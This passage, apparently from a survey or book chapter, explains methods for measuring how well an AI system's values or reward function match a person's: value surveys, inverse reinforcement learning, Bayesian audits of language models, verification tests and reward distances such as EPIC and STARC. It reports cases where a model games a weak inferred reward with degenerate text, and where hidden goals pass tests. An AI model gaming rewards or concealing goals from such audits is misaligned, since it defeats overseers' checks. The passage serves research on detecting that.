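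A label may also reflect the task more than anyone's values. The most common value among users was "authenticity", which came up most often when they wanted marketing content, fiction or career materials. Wanting an advertisement to sound authentic is weak evidence of how someone lives.

Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, which is reassuring, but a label such as "helpfulness" would fit almost any competent reply. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour in its own conversations. Having another company's model label the same conversations would show how much this predisposition affects the labels.

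### Do models have stable priorities?

All these methods assume that a model has priorities and that different prompts would reveal roughly the same ones. Researchers disagree about how far this is true.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes a strong case that models' preferences are coherent. It collected forced choices between possible states of the world from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would form a cycle in 25% of cases, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about any three options are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The paper also fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model, to the choices, and its scores matched larger models' choices more accurately.

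The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* gives forced choices to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model picks one option from each of thousands of pairs of prominent people, companies or countries, and the Center turns the choices into a single ranking. The ranking alone is not evidence of coherence, since one can fit a ranking even to random answers. Forced choices are also open to Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine, because a model that would treat two countries equally still has to pick one.

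Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested whether models' moral verdicts change with the language. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

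Such a change could come from the language of the story or from the language the model reasons in before it answers. Li and colleagues separated the two by testing nine models on every combination, such as an English story with instructions to reason in Chinese. Changing the story's language shifted verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the reasoning language shifted them by 7.2. These figures compare overall rates, so verdicts that flipped in opposite directions cancel out, and the share of individual verdicts that changed could be larger.

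However, the same study's finding that models are more lenient than people looks fairly stable. Twelve of the 13 models tested were more lenient on the Reddit dilemmas, and all 13 were on the Chinese ones. On average, the models condemned the writer in 39.6% of the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 53.6% for the forum's users. For the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 29.7% and 50%. These gaps of 14 and 20 points are much larger than the average effect of language. The human verdicts don't come from representative samples, though.

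The two sides partly measure different things. A model could rank A above B above C in English and reverse the order in Chinese without producing a cycle in either language. An absence of cycles also doesn't show that the ranking concerns values, because a model that always picked the option with the longer description would produce no cycles.

The order of the options raises a similar problem. If a model favours whichever option comes first, the habit looks like a preference when the evaluator uses only one order, and like indifference when the evaluator averages over both. To tell the habit from indifference, the evaluator has to look at the results for each order separately.

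Large models therefore seem to have measurable priorities under stated conditions, but we can't assume that one profile will hold across every language and format. People's answers also vary to some extent, as when Chinese speakers judged the footbridge dilemma differently in English. An evaluator can ask each question in several wordings, in both orders and in every language the users speak, and report how far the answers spread. If two models differ by less than that spread, their profiles give little reason to prefer one over the other.

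### Stated values and chosen actions

People often fail to act on the values they profess, which psychologists call the value-action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces ValueActionLens, a test that looks for the same gap in models. The test combines 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values into 7,392 cases. For each case, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

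The researchers first asked the tested model how much it agreed with the value in that setting. In a separate task, they asked it to choose between the two actions, shown in shuffled order. They used eight versions of the prompt for each task and averaged the answers.

Across seven models, the chosen action contradicted the stated value in 14% to 19% of cases. Yet the main alignment rates sound much worse, ranging from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These are F1 scores, which here leave out every case where the model agreed with the value both times:

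F1 = 2 × (disagreed both times) / [2 × (disagreed both times) + contradictions]

Suppose that in 100 cases a model agrees both times in 75, disagrees both times in 10, and contradicts itself in 15. It is consistent in 85% of cases, but its F1 score for disagreement is only 20/35, or 0.57. The 85% overstates how well the model's stated values predict its choices, because models agree with most values anyway. If the contradictions split evenly between the two directions, a model that ignored its stated values when choosing but agreed just as often would still be consistent in about 71% of cases, with an F1 score of about 0.18. By either measure, the stated values in this example only partly predict the choices.

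Some of the gap may come from faulty test items. Shen and colleagues had people from relevant cultures check a sample of 90 cases, and the checkers judged 88% of the actions correct. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting but always chose to criticise members of its group openly rather than show them "unwavering support", a choice many loyal people would also make.

Choosing between two written actions is still a kind of questionnaire. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) had models write advice instead. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o first labelled whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. It then wrote the advice, and an AI judge labelled the values in it. On average, the difference between the two sets of labels was equivalent to about 3.4 of the ten values being off by one step,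 such as from "encourage" to "neutral".

When GPT-4o reasoned first, the gap between its stated values and its advice grew slightly, to about 3.6 steps. In a comparison of four models on 500 dilemmas, reasoning first reduced agreement in three and increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. But the scoring treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so a model that endorses security will show a gap if it gives brief advice about an awkward dinner, even if nothing in that advice goes against security.

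### When a match is evidence about conduct

A matching profile is good evidence of how a model will behave when it will be answering similar questions. For example, if a newspaper plans to let readers ask a model about abortion law, the model's answers to survey questions on that topic are nearly the same behaviour readers will see, provided the questions are in the readers' language and the format they will use.

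A close profile is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave when its work is unlike the test, such as booking travel or editing a company's files. Its opinion on whether rich people deserve their wealth does little to predict whether it will spend a customer's money without asking. An evaluator could test the connection by scoring several models on a sample of the real tasks and checking whether those with closer profiles behaved better.

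Even a profile that predicted conduct perfectly might be the wrong target. To reduce the distance on the jobs question to 0, the model would have to agree 20% of the time that men have more right to a job than women. An employer who used it to shortlist candidates could then get discriminatory advice one time in five. Surveys also record people's prejudices and mistakes, and many people would want an assistant to be fairer or better informed than the average respondent.

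Public opinion may also reflect what a government allows people to read. Why Evolution Is True quotes The Economist on a study by Hannah Waight and co-authors, who asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the regime, compared with their answers in English. If the state media that models learned from had also shaped people's survey answers, that would partly explain any match between the two.

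On contested questions, an assistant that sets out the arguments may serve people on both sides better than one that takes sides in proportion to the polls, even though its replies match none of the survey's options. Matching the distribution of people's answers makes more sense when a model stands in for a population, for example when a researcher wants to test a questionnaire before paying respondents. For an assistant, a profile of its answers is more useful for detecting a lean that its developers didn't intend. They would then have to decide whether that lean was a fault.

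## Can values be inferred from behaviour?

A man who says in a survey that his health matters most may still drive to a shop five minutes' walk away. An evaluator who distrusts what people say can instead look for values that would explain what they do.

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices and call them revealed preferences. The equivalent method in AI is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

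The method has two uses in estimating alignment. Researchers could apply it to a person's conduct to obtain the reference values, or to an AI system's conduct to learn what the system tends to pursue. The second use would make it easier to predict the system's behaviour outside the tests, which was Santos-Grueiro's concern.

Both uses require the reward function to be the right one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with imitation. If an engineer wants a robot to copy a skilled driver and the robot drives well, it doesn't matter whether the inferred reward function is the driver's. An evaluator who plans to judge other behaviour by that function needs it to be correct.

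### From conduct to a reward function

The researcher first describes the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process, with the same states, actions and transitions that Barez and Torr used, and adds a discount rate γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as the same reward now. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. A visit to the dentist has a low immediate reward but may have a high Q.

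The researcher also has to assume something about how people choose. If people always took the best action, a single slip would rule out their true reward function. Many researchers therefore use the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a|s) = exp(β × Q(s,a)) / Σ over actions b of exp(β × Q(s,b))

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best action. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the gap in scores replaced by β times the gap in Q.

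Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time and nothing further depends on the choice, so that Q is just the reward. Then

β × (R_A − R_B) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

If a person chooses A over B 73% of the time, a gap of 1 with β = 1 fits their choices, and so does a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. The person may mildly prefer A and choose with some care, or strongly prefer A and choose carelessly. Observing more choices between A and B wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same 73%. The difference would matter if an assistant had to divide a budget between this person and someone else.

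A researcher who reports only one best-fitting reward function hides this uncertainty. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives every candidate a probability and updates it as evidence comes in:

P(R | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | R) × P(R)

For example, a commuter chooses each morning between the train and her car. Suppose the researcher sets β = 1 and considers three equally likely candidates: the train is better by 1, the two are equally good, or the car is better by 1. If she takes the train on 7 of 10 mornings, the candidates' probabilities become 68%, 31% and 1%. If she takes it on 70 of 100, the first candidate's probability rises above 99.9%.

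That 99.9% depends on which candidates the researcher included. A fourth candidate, in which the train is better by 10 and β is 0.1, would have predicted her choices exactly as well as the first, so the odds between those two would have stayed where the researcher set them at the start.

### Different rewards, same conduct

Identifiability is whether the data could, in principle, single out one answer. Rewards fail this test in several ways, some more serious than others.

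Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. This is harmless for one person, since the order of their preferences stays the same. But a measure like Barez and Torr's averages over people, so whoever gets the larger numbers has more influence on the average.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for each step from s to s′ as follows:

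new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best plan stays the same, because whatever the change adds when someone enters a state, it takes away again when they leave. Suppose the commuter's γ is 0.9 and, under the old rewards, going from home to the station is worth 0, going on from there to the office is worth 5, and driving straight to the office is worth 4. Now set Φ to 10 for the station and 0 for home and the office:

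| | Home to station | Station to office | Train in total | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rewards | 0 | 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4 |
| New rewards | 9 | −5 | 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4 |

She takes the train under both sets of rewards. Under the old rewards she likes arriving at work by train, while under the new ones she loves stations and hates what comes after. If she became more impatient and her γ fell to 0.5, she would take the car under the old rewards (4 against 2.5) but still take the train under the new ones (6.5 against 4).

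Moving reward between the possible results of an action also leaves a person's choices unchanged, as long as the average stays the same. If half the buses are late, a person who gets a reward of 4 from a punctual bus and 0 from a late one averages 2, and so does a person with those rewards swapped. Their choices would be identical, so an observer couldn't tell which of them prefers punctual buses.

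Skalse and Abate proved that these three changes are the only ones that preserve the ranking of all policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. If the noisy-choice model is true and the researcher has unlimited data, the correct γ and the correct transitions, the inferred reward function will rank every policy as the person's own would. The researcher can then tell which of two assistants would serve the person better in those surroundings. If the surroundings change, the ranking may no longer be correct. For instance, if only 10% of buses were late, one of the two people above would average 3.6 and the other 0.4.

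### Goals and irrationality

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows roughly how the person turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and wants to recover both p and R.

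Any reward function at all fits any conduct, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that conduct. More awkwardly, every explanation has a mirror image. Take someone who always drinks tea rather than coffee:

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward | tea |
| Mirror image | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward | tea |

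In general, define the mirror planner −p by the rule that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A person who wants the opposite of everything and is perfectly perverse in pursuing it therefore acts just like the original person.

The usual way to exclude absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The mirror image is about as simple as the original, because it needs little more than two extra minus signs. They also show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, which needs hardly anything beyond a description of the behaviour.

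The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a true account of human planning must include every quirk. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem remains without it, since the mirror image alone shows that simplicity can't determine even whether a person likes tea.

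A smoker is a more realistic example than the perverse tea drinker. He may enjoy smoking and think it worth the risk, or he may want to stop and keep failing, and his behaviour fits both explanations. An assistant that accepted the first would order more cigarettes, while one that accepted the second might suggest nicotine patches.

Inferring the wrong values can be harmful. Regret is the value a person loses, by their own standard, when an agent does something other than the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and co-authors to show that, without any assumption about the planner, whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some possible reward function.

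Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone. The assumption that people don't usually want the opposite of what they choose seems about as safe as an assumption can be. The assumptions needed to interpret the smoker's behaviour are much more disputable, and an evaluator who relies on them should state them.

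### When the assumed model of choice is wrong

Real people don't follow the noisy-choice model exactly. Skalse and Abate found that how wrong the model can be before the inferred rewards mislead depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the model can be quite inaccurate, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper that restates these results, suggests that the second condition could be dropped for many reasonable algorithms.

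To rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only in its value of β. Suppose a diner usually orders the dish she likes best but, out of habit, seldom orders the one she likes second best. The researcher will identify her favourite correctly but get the rest of the ranking wrong. This is a problem for alignment estimates because AI systems seldom do exactly the best thing, so an evaluator has to judge how good their second-best actions are. The older assumption that people always choose optimally is worse, because it must be exactly right even to find the best policy.

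Nearly all models of choice fail if the researcher has the wrong discount rate or the wrong transitions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Any error in the discount rate or the transitions, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one. At that distance the two are nearly orthogonal, so one gives little guidance about the other. This result contradicts Skalse and Abate's presumption in 2022 that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

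The bus example helps explain how a tiny error can do this. A reward of 1,000 for a punctual bus and −996 for a late one also averages 2 if half the buses are late. If in fact 49% are late, the average is about 22. An error of one percentage point changes the average by a factor of about eleven because the rewards are large and almost cancel.

Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. Researchers always have some such error because they see a limited number of choices. They also cannot expect to know the discount rate exactly, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably.

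But these are worst cases, so they show that the method has no guarantee, not how often it fails in practice. Hardly anyone would value a punctual bus at 1,000 and a late one at −996, and a researcher who excluded such extreme rewards in advance might avoid much of the trouble. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates could help, provided the true reward function is still among them. Repeating the analysis with several plausible discount rates would also be sensible. If the train beats the car at all of them, the exact rate doesn't matter much for that conclusion.

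### Adding other evidence

One reply to the identifiability results is to observe people in more varied surroundings. Watching the same passengers on a route where 10% of buses are late would soon show which of them like punctuality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity. Observing more environments doesn't rule out the mirror image, which behaves like the original in all of them.

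Researchers can also build known biases into the planner. Evans and co-authors, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Under the noisy-choice model, someone who stays up every night for one more episode would appear to value television more than sleep. Using a model that allows for short-sighted planning, researchers could infer that the person values sleep more but fails to look ahead. This method works only for biases that researchers think to include, and it relies on a judgement about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

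A third source of evidence is what people say. We could ask the smoker whether he wants to quit, and his answer would help a great deal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, though, answering a question is also an action, and some possible planners would make him say the opposite of what he wants. His answer helps because we assume that people usually mean what they say.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with observed behaviour. It separates what a value means from how much it matters to a particular agent. To learn the meaning, its algorithm fits a reward function for each value to pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to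 find the weights on these reward functions that would best reproduce the agent's behaviour. Comparisons are useful for the first task because if an agent always picks its favourite option, its choices don't show how it ranks the others.

In their running example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2:

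city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway, although it is the less efficient route. An observer could easily conclude from this one choice that the driver put sustainability first.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people at all costs). After training on 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned reward functions agreed with the true ones on at least 98.7% of test pairs, and the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true weights.

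The other simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. For an agent with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Roads that save time in this network tend to save fuel too, so different weights can lead to the same journeys. The inferred weights still ranked 95% of randomly chosen pairs of routes correctly, which may be good enough for a navigation app. But they would make a poor value profile, because an agent with no interest in sustainability appears to have some. Including more journeys where the faster road burned more fuel would help separate sustainability from efficiency.

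All the agents were simulated, and the algorithm had access to their complete policies rather than a limited record of what they did. The firefighters also chose by the same kind of noisy rule that the algorithm assumes. The results therefore show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they don't address Skalse and Abate's worry about wrong assumptions. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means, and that enough of one value can always make up for a lack of another. The second assumption fails for someone who wouldn't break a promise to save any amount of time.

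### Inferring a language model's objective

Some of these difficulties are smaller with an AI system, because an evaluator can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and change the surroundings at will. But the assumptions people share about each other's wants and mistakes may not apply to a language model.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on six small language models, the largest of which, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion parameters. So that they would know the right answer, they first trained each model to avoid toxic text, using a separate toxicity classifier as the source of reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. On high-risk prompts, the original models produced toxic text roughly 12–26% of the time. After training, most did so 2% of the time or less.

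For each prompt, the researchers took one continuation of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the trained model and one from the original. They used the model's internal representation to turn each text into a list of numbers, or features, and assumed that each text's reward was a weighted sum of its features. They treated the trained model's text as the preferred one in each pair and used the Bradley-Terry model to update a probability distribution over the weights. They did this in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced.

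For Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed with every round and the inferred reward became more accurate at telling the two kinds of text apart. Larger models generally gave better results. The method's uncertainty also rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, so an auditor can use it to tell when not to rely on the inferred reward.

In the most demanding test, Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to retrain the original model. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward. With the reward from round one, the model learned to score well by producing repetitive text that wandered off topic and ended abruptly. A reward function can evidently be good enough to sort existing texts without accurately describing what people want.

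The retraining test is better evidence than the narrowing of the distribution, because more data nearly always narrows the distribution in a statistical model of this kind, whether or not the model's assumptions are true. If no weighted sum of the features could capture toxicity, the distribution would still narrow around the best of the wrong answers. However, the retraining test relied on the true reward, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know. The auditor could still retrain the original model on the inferred reward and check whether it then behaves like the audited model.

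Even then, the auditor would need the original model, which a developer may not release. The method compares the two versions, so it shows what training changed rather than all of the model's goals. If both versions flattered users equally, the inferred reward would give flattery little or no weight.

Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may be too simple for complex behaviour, that the result depends on the quality of the features, and that small models and a toxicity classifier may not represent larger models and human judgements. They also treated each continuation as a single step with no later consequences, which is reasonable for 20 tokens of text and avoids assumptions about discount rates or transitions. An auditor who wanted to know what a model pursues over a long task, such as running a company's accounts for a month, would have to make those assumptions, which would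 introduce errors.

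## How can an AI's goals be tested against a person's?

A person's behaviour may not be enough to recover their reward function. But if an evaluator has a good estimate of that function, perhaps because the person helped to write it down, the evaluator can ask how much reward the person would lose by letting an AI agent act for them.

### Regret in every state

That loss is the agent's regret. Let V\*(s) be the total discounted reward the person can expect from state s if every later action is the best one by their own reward function. Let V(s) be what they can expect, by the same reward function, if the agent chooses the actions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call an agent ε-value aligned in an environment if

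V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

and exactly aligned if ε is 0.

This condition is much stricter than the average A because it must hold in every state. A self-driving car that drives perfectly on the road but would speed up on the pavement fails the condition, even if it never leaves the road.

Regret is measured in the units of the person's reward function, so a regret of 5 may be minor or severe. Dividing it by the gap between the best and worst possible results gives a number from 0 to 1, and one minus that number could serve as m(x), the score for fit.

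### Choosing the right question

Imagine an agent that books travel and describes each option by the hours and the number of £10 notes it saves. The person's weights on these two features are (2, 1), so an hour is worth £20 to her. The agent's weights are (1, 2), which correspond to £5 an hour.

| Choice | Person's scores | Agent's scores | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) or (0, 1) | 6 or 1 | 3 or 2 | 0 |
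| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

She and the agent would both rather save three hours than £10, so that choice doesn't show how their goals differ. When the choice is between one hour and £10, the agent takes the money. Its regret is 2 − 1 = 1, which is worth £10 to her.

Each of the person's preferences rules out some weights. An agent with weights w₁ on saving time and w₂ on saving money agrees with her on the three-hour question only if 3w₁ > w₂, and on the one-hour question only if w₁ > w₂. If both weights are known to be positive, the second inequality implies the first, and the evaluator can drop the three-hour question. Otherwise the evaluator needs both questions, because an agent with weights (−1, −2), which dislikes saving either time or money, would pass the one-hour question and fail the three-hour one.

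An agent with weights (1.1, 1) passes both. But given a choice between saving ten hours and saving £150, it would take the money (15 against 11), while the person would take the time (20 against 15), so the agent's choice has a regret of 5. Passing the test shows that the agent is aligned for the choices the evaluator used to build the test, so an evaluator who expects larger trade-offs has to include them.

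### Value alignment verification

Brown and colleagues extend this idea to tasks with many steps. They replace an option's features with the discounted totals of those features that the person can expect from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. Each pairing of a best action with a worse one in the same state gives an inequality. The evaluator uses linear programming to find and discard the inequalities that follow from the others. The few that remain can be used to test any number of agents.

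Brown and colleagues prove that passing the test guarantees exact alignment in that environment, given two assumptions. The agent must always choose the best action by its own reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. If the booking agent's reward function also counted commission from airlines, questions about hours and money might never reveal it.

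An aligned agent can still fail a test of its preferences. Suppose a person likes tea and coffee equally and hates juice, and an agent ranks tea first, juice second and coffee last. The agent would always bring tea, which suits the person perfectly, but it would fail a test that made it choose between coffee and juice, because it would pick juice.

The proof covers four kinds of access to the agent: reading its weights, asking for its reward in particular states, asking how much total reward it expects from states and actions, and asking which of two courses of events it prefers. Watching a finite sample of its actions is not enough for exact verification, because an agent that acts at random might happen to do the right thing every time. For example, an agent that misbehaves once in a thousand times would pass 100 checks about 90% of the time.

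In one simulated grid, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each step on land and loses 50 for stepping into water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any agent that met the assumptions: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water. On random grids, tests based on weights or preferences produced no errors. Tests based only on the agent's actions in selected states sometimes passed misaligned agents.

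Brown and colleagues also tried their tests in a driving simulator, where they estimated a simulated person's reward function from that person's preferences between pairs of manoeuvres. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of these needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. However, they counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with the person on a pool of over 1,000 such questions. Predicting that many answers from six is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of how much regret an agent's driving would produce.

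Accuracy peaked at 72% with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves. Guessing would have given about 50%, since they had tried to include similar numbers of aligned and misaligned agents. The 72% is a rough figure because they judged whether each agent was really aligned from one planned drive, a procedure they call unjustified.

They also prove that an evaluator who can build any environment and see the agent's whole policy in it needs at most two environments to verify ε-alignment in all environments with the same states and the same reward function for the person, including those the agent has not yet met. The evaluator rescales the person's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In each state, the agent can either stay forever or gamble on moving permanently to the best state or the worst.

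Suppose the person scores a state 0.6, γ is 0.9, and the evaluator accepts a regret of 0.2 out of a possible 10. The agent should stay in one environment, where the gamble has a 59% chance of success, and gamble in the other, where the chance is 61%. If it does both, its own score for the state is between 0.59 and 0.61, which is close enough. But the evaluator needs the agent's choice in every state, so the number of choices to inspect could still be enormous even with only two environments.

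### Distances between reward functions

A test gives only a pass or a fail, so researchers have defined distances between reward functions to measure how far apart two sets of goals are.

One way to test an AI's goals against a person's is to compare their reward functions directly, because good behaviour can hide bad goals. Suppose someone wants parcels left in the porch, or with a neighbour if the porch is locked, and on the pavement only as a last resort. An agent that ranks the pavement second will behave perfectly until someone locks the porch. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses an abstract version of this example to introduce EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure of the distance between reward functions.

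EPIC first removes potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing the best plan. It replaces each reward with

R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. In the commuter's case, shaping added 9 to the reward for reaching the station and took 10 from every step that left it. The term γR(s′,A,S′) brings in those lower later rewards, discounted to 9, and they cancel the bonus.

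EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen sample of steps, the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Because correlation ignores scale, doubling every reward makes no difference.

The booking example has only one step, so there is no shaping to remove. If time in hours and money in units of £10 vary independently and equally across the sampled options, ρ is 0.8 and D is 0.32. If time varies ten times as much, D falls to 0.07, even though the person's and the agent's weights haven't changed, because most choices in that sample depend on time and both like saving it.

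Gleave and colleagues prove that if one agent is optimal for the person's reward function and another for the learned one, the second agent's regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the person's rewards, and K reflects how well the sample covers the steps the agents take. K is 1 with perfect coverage and larger otherwise. If an agent spends its time in situations that are a hundred times rarer in the sample, K is at least 100. The bound is loose. If rewards are all 1 or −1 and γ is 0.9, regret can't exceed 20, but a distance of 0.1 gives a bound of 16 even with perfect coverage. If K is 2, the bound is 32, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum regret.

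EPIC distances were more informative in experiments than the bound suggests. In a simulated maze, learned reward functions with a small distance from the true one led to good results, even after the researchers moved the wall. But Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function called Mirage to defeat the method. It matched the true one except near a remote spot, where it offered a larger reward than the goal did. Agents trained on it scored about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true rewards. The measured distance was still only 0.017 when the sample came from random movement, and practically 0 when it came from an expert policy that went straight to the goal. It rose to 0.40 when the sample came from a mixture of the two, which explored behind the wall.

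Wide coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on steps unlike those in their training data, where the functions' outputs are unreliable. Work on these distances continues, for example in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) offers a family of distances with stronger guarantees. The method, Standardised Reward Comparison, removes potential shaping and ignores how reward is divided between the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same. It then scales both reward functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

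Suppose an agent changes its policy in a way its own reward function approves of, or at least doesn't object to. For a given environment and STARC distance d, there are positive constants U and L such that

- the person's loss from any such change is at most U × range × d
- for some such change, the loss is at least L × range × d

where the range is the gap between the best and worst policies by the person's standard. Low worst-case regret relative to the range therefore requires a small distance, and a small distance guarantees it. Unlike Gleave and colleagues' bound, this covers agents that improve by their own standard without becoming optimal.

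EPIC gives no such guarantee because it measures regret against the size of the rewards. Rewards can be huge while the range is tiny, as with the bus passenger, whose rewards of 1,000 and −996 almost cancel.

STARC's guarantee applies to only one environment. If half the buses are late, STARC gives a distance of 0 between the two passengers who differ only in whether they prefer punctual or late buses, because both would rank all policies in the same order. EPIC would give them a distance above 0, which is useful to know if the timetable might improve. An evaluator who knows where an agent will work should prefer STARC. One who expects the environment to change has a reason to compute EPIC as well, or to repeat STARC with several plausible sets of transitions.

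Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856. In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated by sampling, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself in a simulated robot arm task. The estimated distance was about 0.9 when the true distance was 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. They suggest that noise can only raise the estimate. The estimates still ranked four alternative reward functions in the expected order, so they could help someone choose between agents, though they could not be used to certify an individual agent.

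### Checking the reasons

An evaluator can sometimes detect a wrong goal without finding a situation where it causes wrong behaviour. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs. The car may have learned to stop only when a person and a dog are together, or to stop for either one. Both rules fit the data, but a car following the first might hit a stray dog.

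In this method, a tester picks a situation from the data and asks the system to explain that situation's reward. The system reports how much each feature contributed. The tester can see the problem from a low figure for "dog", even though no stray dog has ever appeared. The system then gives an explanation from another reward function that fits the data. The tester says which explanation is closer to the right reasoning, and the system updates its probabilities.

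If the reward function is a weighted sum of features and the explanation is its gradient (how fast the reward changes with each feature), the explanation lists the weights, so one fully correct explanation from the tester gives all the weights. If the tester only ranks pairs of explanations, each ranking halves the possible sets of weights on average, and about seven rankings would remove 99% of them. These calculations assume that the tester makes no mistakes and, for the rankings, that the explanations are random.

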